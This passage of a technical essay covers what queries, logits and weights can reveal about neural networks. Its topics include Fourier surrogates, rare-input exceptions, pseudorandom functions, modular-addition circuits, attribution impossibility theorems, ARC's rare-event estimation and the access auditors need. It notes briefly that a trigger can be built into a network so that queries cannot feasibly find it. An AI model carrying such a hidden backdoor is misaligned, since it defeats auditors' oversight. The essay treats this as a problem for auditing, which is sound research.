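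If we see only the model's text, we can treat each sampled answer as a noisy query, recording "true" as +1 and "false" as −1. If the model answers "true" with probability $q(m)$, the average answer is $2q(m)-1$, so multiplying the answers by a parity function and averaging gives an unbiased estimate of that function's coefficient. Hoeffding's inequality requires only independent values between −1 and +1, so about 1,060 random masks, with one sampled answer each, are still enough for an accuracy of 0.1. Goldreich-Levin also works if the model samples the two answers in each pair independently. In SPEX, where each batch has 256 queries, sampling adds noise with a standard deviation of up to $1/16$ to each bin's total, so coefficients below about 0.1 would be hard to decode.

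The main loss is sensitivity. Suppose removing a word lowers the probability of "true" from 99% to 98%, which is a drop of 0.7 in log-odds. If the provider reports probabilities, one query with the word and one without it are enough to measure the drop exactly. With sampled answers, detecting the difference at three standard errors takes about 2,700 answers with the word and another 2,700 without it.

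Noise also lowers the faithfulness score of a perfect surrogate. If $q$ is 0.3 on half of all masks and 0.7 on the rest, each mask's average answer is ±0.4, and these averages account for only 16% of the variance of single answers. Averaging ten answers per test mask raises the highest possible score to about 66%.

Always taking the model's most likely answer removes the sampling noise but creates new interactions. For example, the features do not interact in the logit $m_1+m_2+m_3-1.5$. But the label is positive when at least two of the three features are present, and a quarter of its variance comes from the interaction among all three.

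### Features that depend on one another

When an experimenter chooses masks at random, their bits are independent by design. The independence assumption matters more when the features are the actual inputs. In the tables that Koriche and Bounia studied, for example, independent sampling produced some combinations of features that no real person could have.

Heidari and Khardon (2025), in *Learning DNF through Generalized Fourier Representations*, extend the Fourier expansion to dependent features by describing the distribution as a *Bayesian network*. This is a diagram in which each feature has a probability that depends only on certain earlier features, its parents. Their basis function for a feature is

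$$\phi_v(x)=\frac{x_v-\mu_v}{\sigma_v},$$

where $\mu_v$ and $\sigma_v$ are the mean and standard deviation of feature $v$ given the values of its parents. Products of these functions still average to zero against one another, so every function has a unique expansion and Parseval's identity holds.

The search for heavy coefficients needs only a small change when features depend on one another. The experimenter must order the features so that parents come before their children. They then sample the earlier features once, complete the input twice using the conditional probabilities, and query both versions. For functions with values between −1 and +1, the number of queries grows as $1/\theta^4$ times a logarithmic factor, much as it does for independent features.

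However, a nonzero coefficient no longer shows that the network uses a feature. Suppose $x_1$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and $x_2$ equals 1 with probability 0.7 if $x_1=1$ and 0.3 if $x_1=0$. A network that returns $x_2$ and ignores $x_1$ has the expansion

$$x_2=0.5+0.2\,\phi_1+0.46\,\phi_2 .$$

The coefficient of 0.2 on $x_1$ appears because $x_1$ helps to predict $x_2$. The same thing happens when an experimenter fills in missing features with values that are realistic given the rest of the input. This makes the inputs look more natural, but it can give credit to features that the network ignores.

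The example also shows why Koriche and Bounia's formula for the error of a set of features does not carry over. With the output rescaled to ±1, the squared coefficients are 0.16 on $x_1$ and 0.84 on $x_2$. The formula gives the set $\{x_2\}$ an error of $(1-0.84)/2=8\%$, although $x_2$ alone determines the output.

Sparsity guarantees also become weaker. For an AND of $d$ conditions, the absolute values of the Fourier coefficients add up to 1 under uniform inputs. Suppose instead that the features form a chain, in which each depends only on the previous one, and that each feature changes the next one's probability by at most $\alpha<0.5$. Heidari and Khardon's bound on this sum is of the order of $\left(\frac{2}{1-2\alpha}\right)^d$, which is about 1,000 for $\alpha=0.4$ and three conditions. Without such a limit on dependence, the sum can grow exponentially with the number of features even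 for a single condition.

### Testing a surrogate on other masks

If replacing a word with a mask token lowers the logit by 3, that is a fact about how the network responds to the masked input, even if the mask token itself caused part of the change. Deleting the word or writing a different sentence may have a different effect.

We can test that assumption by scoring the existing surrogate on new masks that keep words with a different probability. The best additive model of "never fails" at $p=0.5$ predicts −1, 0, 0 and 1 for the four masks, so it is wrong by 1 on each. On masks that keep each word with probability 0.9, its faithfulness is 0.26, while an additive model fitted to such masks scores 0.90. The surrogate with all four Fourier terms scores 1 at both probabilities because it gives the correct output for every mask. A large drop in the score therefore means the surrogate omits terms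 that matter closer to the original text. The test takes one query per new mask and can also be used to compare mask tokens with deletion.

Kang et al. and Butler et al. ran a partial version of this test by removing from complete texts only the few features their surrogates ranked most important.

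## What can queries alone not show?

Scoring a surrogate on fresh masks can show that it omits something important, but those masks are only a sample. The network may behave differently on an input that the sample is very unlikely to include.

### Behaviour on rare inputs

Suppose a function of $n$ bits equals −1 on every input except one, $z$, where it equals +1. We can write it as the constant −1 plus a function that equals 2 at $z$ and 0 everywhere else. The constant contributes nothing to the coefficient of a nonempty set $S$, and the other part contributes at only one of the $2^n$ inputs:

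$$F(S)=\frac{2\,\chi_S(z)}{2^n}=\pm2^{1-n}.$$

With $n=40$, every coefficient except the constant has a magnitude of about $2\times10^{-12}$, so the Goldreich-Levin search would return only the constant at any practical threshold.

Random sampling does no better. A million random queries include $z$ with probability at most $10^6/2^{40}\approx9\times10^{-7}$. Choosing later queries based on earlier answers does not help either, because every answer is −1 until a query hits $z$, so the answers don't indicate which input to try next. If $z$ is equally likely to be any input, no method that makes $q$ queries can find it with probability above $q/2^{40}$.

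If we add this exception to a network that behaves ordinarily elsewhere, a surrogate that misses it will get almost exactly the same faithfulness score as one that captures it.

Random queries can still put an upper bound on how common the exceptions are. If a share $r$ of inputs are exceptions, $N$ random queries miss them all with probability $(1-r)^N\approx e^{-rN}$, which is below 5% when $r$ is more than $3/N$. A million queries without an exception are therefore good evidence that fewer than three inputs in a million are exceptions. But this bound applies only to inputs from the same distribution as the queries. Even within the bound, a system that answers a billion requests a day could fail about 3,000 times a day.

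Many exceptions are also easier to find than a single isolated input. A network that reacts to three particular features does so on an eighth of all random masks. If the logit rises a little with each bit that matches $z$, an experimenter can find $z$ by flipping one bit at a time, which takes 41 queries for 40 bits. However, masking only removes words, so it cannot reveal a trigger phrase that the original sentence does not contain. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone can also build a trigger into a network so that finding the trigger by queries is infeasible.

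### Functions that look random

Some functions are hard to learn even though their behaviour is not rare. A *pseudorandom function* depends on a secret key. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can tell the function apart from one whose outputs all came from coin tosses, even if the algorithm chooses its own queries. Cryptographers have designed many candidates. Nobody has proved any of them secure, but modern encryption depends on the belief that some are.

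No efficient query method can learn a pseudorandom function. Suppose a method could make some queries and then predict the output for a new random input correctly 60% of the time. If the outputs came from coin tosses instead, it would be right only 50% of the time. Checking its predictions would therefore distinguish the pseudorandom function from a random one, which the definition rules out. Noisy parities, by contrast, are hard to learn from random examples but easy to learn with queries.

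The same argument rules out heavy Fourier coefficients. A truly random function of 128 bits has coefficients of about $2^{-64}$. If a pseudorandom function had a coefficient of 0.1, the Goldreich-Levin search would find it and so reveal that the function was not random.

Small networks can compute these functions. A ReLU unit can compute the AND of two bits, and $1-x$ flips a bit, so a network can copy any digital circuit gate by gate. The output bits of the encryption standard AES are practical candidates for pseudorandom functions, and computing AES takes a few tens of thousands of gates.

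Gradient descent is an efficient algorithm, so a network trained with it cannot learn a pseudorandom function from examples of inputs and outputs alone. Somebody would have to write the key into the weights or train the network on the intermediate steps. If a network did learn its task from labelled examples, anyone with enough queries and computation could train a copy in the same way, using the network's answers as labels. But the copy would take about as much data and computation to train as the original, and would be no easier to understand. This argument also covers only inputs like the training data, since training does not determine what the network does on other inputs.

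At least this failure is visible, because a surrogate for a pseudorandom function has a faithfulness near zero on fresh inputs.

### One table of answers, several algorithms

When a task has few possible inputs, we can query them all, which removes both of these problems. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers to add two numbers modulo 59, as a clock adds hours modulo 12. There are only $59^2=3{,}481$ possible pairs, and networks that answered all of them correctly still seemed to use different algorithms.

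Both algorithms place the numbers around a circle. On a 12-hour clock face, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The *clock* algorithm adds the angles to get 390°, which is the same as 30°, the position of 1. This requires multiplying parts of the two inputs, which the transformer's attention mechanism can do.

The *pizza* algorithm instead takes the midpoint of the two positions. The midpoint of 1 and 3 lies towards 2, and the midpoint of 7 and 9 lies towards 8. Both pairs add up to 4 modulo 12, and every pair with this sum has its midpoint on the line through 2 and 8. The network therefore only has to find which line the midpoint is on, which it can do with absolute values rather than multiplication. The method fails for opposite numbers, such as 1 and 7 or 2 and 8, because their midpoints are all at the centre. Networks compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders.

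For a circle of frequency $k$, write $w=2\pi k/59$. The two algorithms give a possible answer $c$ the following logits:

$$\text{clock: }\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big),\qquad \text{pizza: }\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}2\right|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big).$$

What does a Fourier transform of the complete table reveal? If we see only the final answers, the table has a 1 wherever $c$ is the correct sum and a 0 everywhere else. It equals

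$$\frac1{59}\sum_{k=0}^{58}\cos\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{59}.$$

All 59 frequencies have equal weight for every network that answers correctly. The transform shows that the answer depends only on $a+b$, but not which algorithm the network uses to compute it.

A table of logits reveals more. Its transform shows which few frequencies the network uses. It also shows the pizza formula's extra factor, which expands to $\frac2\pi+\frac4{3\pi}\cos(w(a-b))$ plus smaller terms. Multiplying the second term by $\cos(w(a+b-c))$ gives

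$$\frac{2}{3\pi}\Big[\cos\big(w(2a-c)\big)+\cos\big(w(2b-c)\big)\Big].$$

The pizza formula therefore produces terms that involve only one of the two inputs, and each of these terms is a third as large as the main term. The clock formula has no such terms, so the logits are enough to distinguish the two formulas.

The table compares the evidence for two of the networks. One had a fixed attention pattern, so it could not multiply its inputs, and the other had ordinary attention.

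| Evidence | Access needed | Fixed attention ("pizza") | Ordinary attention ("clock") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Text output | All correct | All correct |
| Distance irrelevance: near 0 if the correct answer's logit depends mainly on $a-b$, higher if it does not | Logits | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Similarity of the logit's gradients for the two inputs | Internal vectors for the inputs | 99% | 33% |
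| Accuracy with only the main three circles left | Ability to edit the weights | 91.4% | 100% |

Zhong and colleagues also edited the fixed-attention network to leave only one circle at a time. The pizza formula then explained 99% of the variance of the logits, and the clock formula 75%. Even the wrong formula scores well because the two formulas share their main term. If the logits followed the pizza formula exactly, the clock formula would still explain about 80% of their variance.

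### Does access to the weights settle the mechanism?

Later researchers with full access to the weights disagree about whether there are two algorithms. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, re-examined two of the published networks and trained hundreds more. They grouped the neurons by frequency and studied each group's combined response to all 3,481 pairs. In both the "pizza" and the "clock" network, two directions accounted for over 99% of the variation, and the responses formed a disc. Adding two points on a circle, as the pizza algorithm does, produces this shape. Only networks that receive the two numbers side by side, without adding or averaging them first, formed a torus instead. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock algorithm is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

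*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes both networks as carrying out an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. By that theorem, for example, a number from 0 to 14 is determined by its remainders after division by 3 and 5. Each group of neurons responds to numbers at roughly equal intervals, such as every fourth number, and the groups' combined responses identify one answer. At this level of description, the two networks use the same algorithm despite their low-level differences.

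Whether two networks share a mechanism depends partly on how much detail the description of the mechanism includes. The difference in their logits is less open to dispute, because anyone can measure it from the outputs.

Researchers who study a network's internals also use queries. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues established what one layer of a network does by listing its outputs for all possible inputs, without explaining how the layer computes them.

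Even a complete table may not tell us what its symbols mean. Riemenschneider and Frank (2026), in *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, count the ways to relabel the numbers in addition modulo a prime $p$ so that every equation stays correct. They allow different relabelings for the inputs and the answers:

$$x\mapsto kx+\delta\ \text{ for inputs},\qquad x\mapsto kx+2\delta\ \text{ for answers}.$$

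For example, with $p=5$, $k=2$ and $\delta=1$, the equation $1+2=3$ becomes $3+0=3$. There are $p-1$ choices for $k$ and $p$ for $\delta$, so there are 12,656 relabelings when $p=113$. If the symbols were unfamiliar, the complete addition table would not reveal which answer was zero.

More varied queries can remove this ambiguity. A subtraction table identifies zero, because $a-a=0$ for every $a$. Combining it with a table that gives the larger of two numbers identifies every number. Riemenschneider and Frank observed a similar pattern inside networks that learned the same arithmetic in two made-up languages with no symbols in common. The networks' internal vectors for the same answer in the two languages were almost unrelated after training on addition alone, with a cosine similarity of 0.015, but the similarity was 0.843 after training on both addition and finding the larger of two numbers.

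Having several possible mechanisms matters most when someone relies on one of them as evidence. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) studies circuits, the sub-networks that supposedly carry out a task, when people file them as evidence about a model. It finds that this evidence does not hold up under reasonable changes in the analysis, and that the resulting circuits are not functionally interchangeable, so they differ in more than description.

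Méloux and colleagues found several valid algorithms in a single tiny XOR network. They discuss accepting an explanation that isn't unique, as long as it predicts the network's behaviour or allows researchers to change it. Queries are enough to test the predictions, but testing whether changes to the network's internals have the expected effect requires access to those internals.

### Can feature scores support conclusions about behaviour?

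Even when queries could answer a question, a summary of them might not. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove this for methods that give each feature one score and have two properties:

- *Completeness*: the scores add up to the difference between the output for the input $x$ and the average output for a set of baseline inputs.
- *Linearity*: if the network's output is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

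SHAP has both properties. So does *integrated gradients*, a method that adds up the network's gradients along a path from the baseline to $x$.

The problem appears even in a network with a single input. If $x=0$ and the baseline is 1, completeness forces the score to be $f(0)-f(1)$, so any two functions that equal 0 at 0 and −1 at 1 get the same score of 1. Suppose one function falls steadily as the input goes from 0 to 1, while the other rises to 0.2 at an input of 0.2, then falls in a straight line to −1. A small increase in the input from 0 lowers the first function and raises the second. Adding features that the network ignores does not change this, because of linearity.

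The theorem extends this to any two behaviours that a feature could have near $x$. Suppose someone uses only the scores to decide which behaviour the network has. Let $p_1$ be the lowest probability of a correct decision among networks with the first behaviour, and $p_2$ the lowest among networks with the second. Then

$$p_1+p_2\le1,$$

which a coin toss already achieves. The theorem requires the following conditions:

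1. The feature can vary over a range of values around its value in $x$.
2. The baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood that we are asking about.
3. The possible networks include functions that have either behaviour near $x$ and are piecewise linear elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy this.

This result describes the worst case, and the scores might be more reliable on real networks. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that, for a simple family of random polynomials, the sign of the score differs from the sign of the slope at least a quarter of the time. They then trained ten networks on each of several real datasets and used the scores to predict whether raising a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than chance. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did better on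 simple tables, but no method did so on images.

The theorem does not apply to a Fourier surrogate of measured faithfulness. The theorem's first condition fails because a mask gives each feature only two values. The surrogate also makes a prediction for every mask, which we can check, rather than assigning one score to each feature.

Faithfulness does limit a surrogate's error on the average effect of each feature. Suppose $f$ has a variance of 1 and the surrogate an $R^2$ of 0.99 over all masks, so its mean squared error is 0.01. By Parseval's identity, the squared errors in the coefficients also add up to 0.01, so no coefficient can be wrong by more than 0.1. The average effect of adding a feature is −2 times its coefficient, so the surrogate gives it to within 0.2.

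No particular mask has a comparable guarantee. With 20 features, the complete input is one of about a million masks, so the surrogate's error on it could be as large as $\sqrt{0.01\times2^{20}}\approx102$ without the score falling below 0.99.

A surrogate over masks also cannot show how the output changes between the two values of a feature. In the one-input example, the only masked inputs are 0 and 1, where the two functions agree. The same surrogate fits both functions perfectly but does not show whether a small increase in the input raises or lowers the output.

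More queries resolve both problems. Measuring the effect of removing one word takes two queries, and testing a small increase takes one query at the original value and one slightly above it. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question exactly, then evaluating the model as many times as needed to answer it. Their theorem limits what we can infer from scores but not what we can learn from queries.

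### Can the weights beat sampling?

Reading the weights might solve the problem of rare behaviour, which more queries do not. The isolated exception at the start of this section could come from a single ReLU unit that computes the AND of 40 bits. Anyone who saw its weights could calculate, without running the network, that it is active on exactly one input in $2^{40}$.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research non-profit, wants to do this for neural networks in general. Eric Neyman's *ARC progress update* (2025) gives the example of a catastrophe that happens only if three conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If the network's structure shows that the conditions are independent, their probabilities can be multiplied to give $10^{-18}$. Observing the catastrophe by random sampling would take about $10^{18}$ samples, but estimating the three probabilities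 separately takes only millions.

ARC conjectures that something similar is possible for every network. Its *matching sampling principle* is that every network has an explanation, no longer than the network itself, that an algorithm can use to estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as sampling does in the same time. The algorithm must deduce the estimate from the network's structure, not generalise from sampled outputs. Neyman expects the explanations to be far too complex for people to understand, so the programme aims to calculate facts about a network's behaviour rather than to help people understand the network.

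Calculating a single unit's average output can be more accurate than estimating it from samples. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent standard normal variables, the average of $\max(0,\,3x_1+4x_2)$ is exactly $5/\sqrt{2\pi}\approx1.995$. An estimate from 10,000 samples would typically be off by about 0.03.

Later layers are harder because their inputs are correlated and no longer normally distributed. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) handle this by tracking *cumulants*. These are the means, variances and covariances of the activations, and higher-order quantities that measure how far their distribution is from normal. The algorithm updates cumulants up to a chosen order $K$, one layer at a time. For wide enough networks, its mean squared error falls as $1/n^K$, where $n$ is the number of units per layer.

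They tested it on multilayer perceptrons (MLPs, networks in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer) with random weights and 256 units per layer. In networks with two hidden layers, the best versions had a mean squared error around 1,000 times lower than sampling did for the same number of arithmetic operations. With four hidden layers, the error was 10 to 100 times lower. With eight, the advantage disappeared at $K=4$.

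With a budget equivalent to 5,695 samples, sampling for events rarer than about one in 5,700 is less accurate than guessing that their probability is zero. The algorithm's typical error was still below 30% for events a hundred times rarer than that. The algorithm beat sampling and three other methods until the events were nearly 10,000 times rarer.

These networks were untrained, however. The method relies on the statistical regularity of random weights, and Wu and colleagues say it has good guarantees only before training. It also needs a formula for the distribution of inputs, which nobody has for ordinary text. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, ARC's summary of the work, compares random networks to the base case of a proof by induction, and ARC expects the step to trained networks to be much harder. In 2025, Neyman reported substantial progress but no complete solution for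 networks with one hidden layer in which only the output weights are trained.

The weights of a trained network may not be enough either. Wu and colleagues think estimating its behaviour will probably require a record of how training changed the weights, because the record helps separate learned structure from randomness.

### How much access do auditors need?

An auditor can show that a system can do something harmful by finding one query that makes it do so, but showing that it never does requires ruling out inputs that nobody has tried. This difference explains much of the disagreement about how much access auditors need.

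The 2024 paper *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* argues that auditors should also have access to the weights, activations and gradients. One backward pass through a network shows how the output responds to a small change in each input value, whereas estimating this from queries takes at least one query per value. Auditors can use gradients to search for harmful inputs much more efficiently. With the weights, they can also fine-tune the model to test for abilities that ordinary prompts do not reveal. The paper also recommends giving auditors documents and training data, which can suggest where to look for problems.

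One objection is that sharing the weights makes theft more likely. According to the paper, developers can limit this risk, for example by letting auditors compute gradients or fine-tune a model through a controlled interface without downloading it.

Another objection is that internal evidence can be harder to interpret than outputs. Two auditors who run the same query on the same version of a model can compare the answers directly, but they may extract different circuits from the model and have no agreed way to choose between those circuits. This is a reason not to replace behavioural tests with internal evidence. The objection is weaker when auditors use gradients or fine-tuning to find harmful behaviour, because anyone can then confirm the finding with an ordinary query.

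Finding no hidden behaviour is less conclusive than finding some, even with full access to the network. Gradients may be zero everywhere near an isolated input that triggers unusual behaviour, so they can't guide a search towards it. No method yet reliably estimates the probability of very rare behaviour in large trained networks. Auditors can still report how they searched and what failure rate their tests rule out for a stated distribution of inputs.

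Providing logits would disclose less than sharing the weights, and the logits were enough to distinguish the clock and pizza formulas in the modular addition networks.
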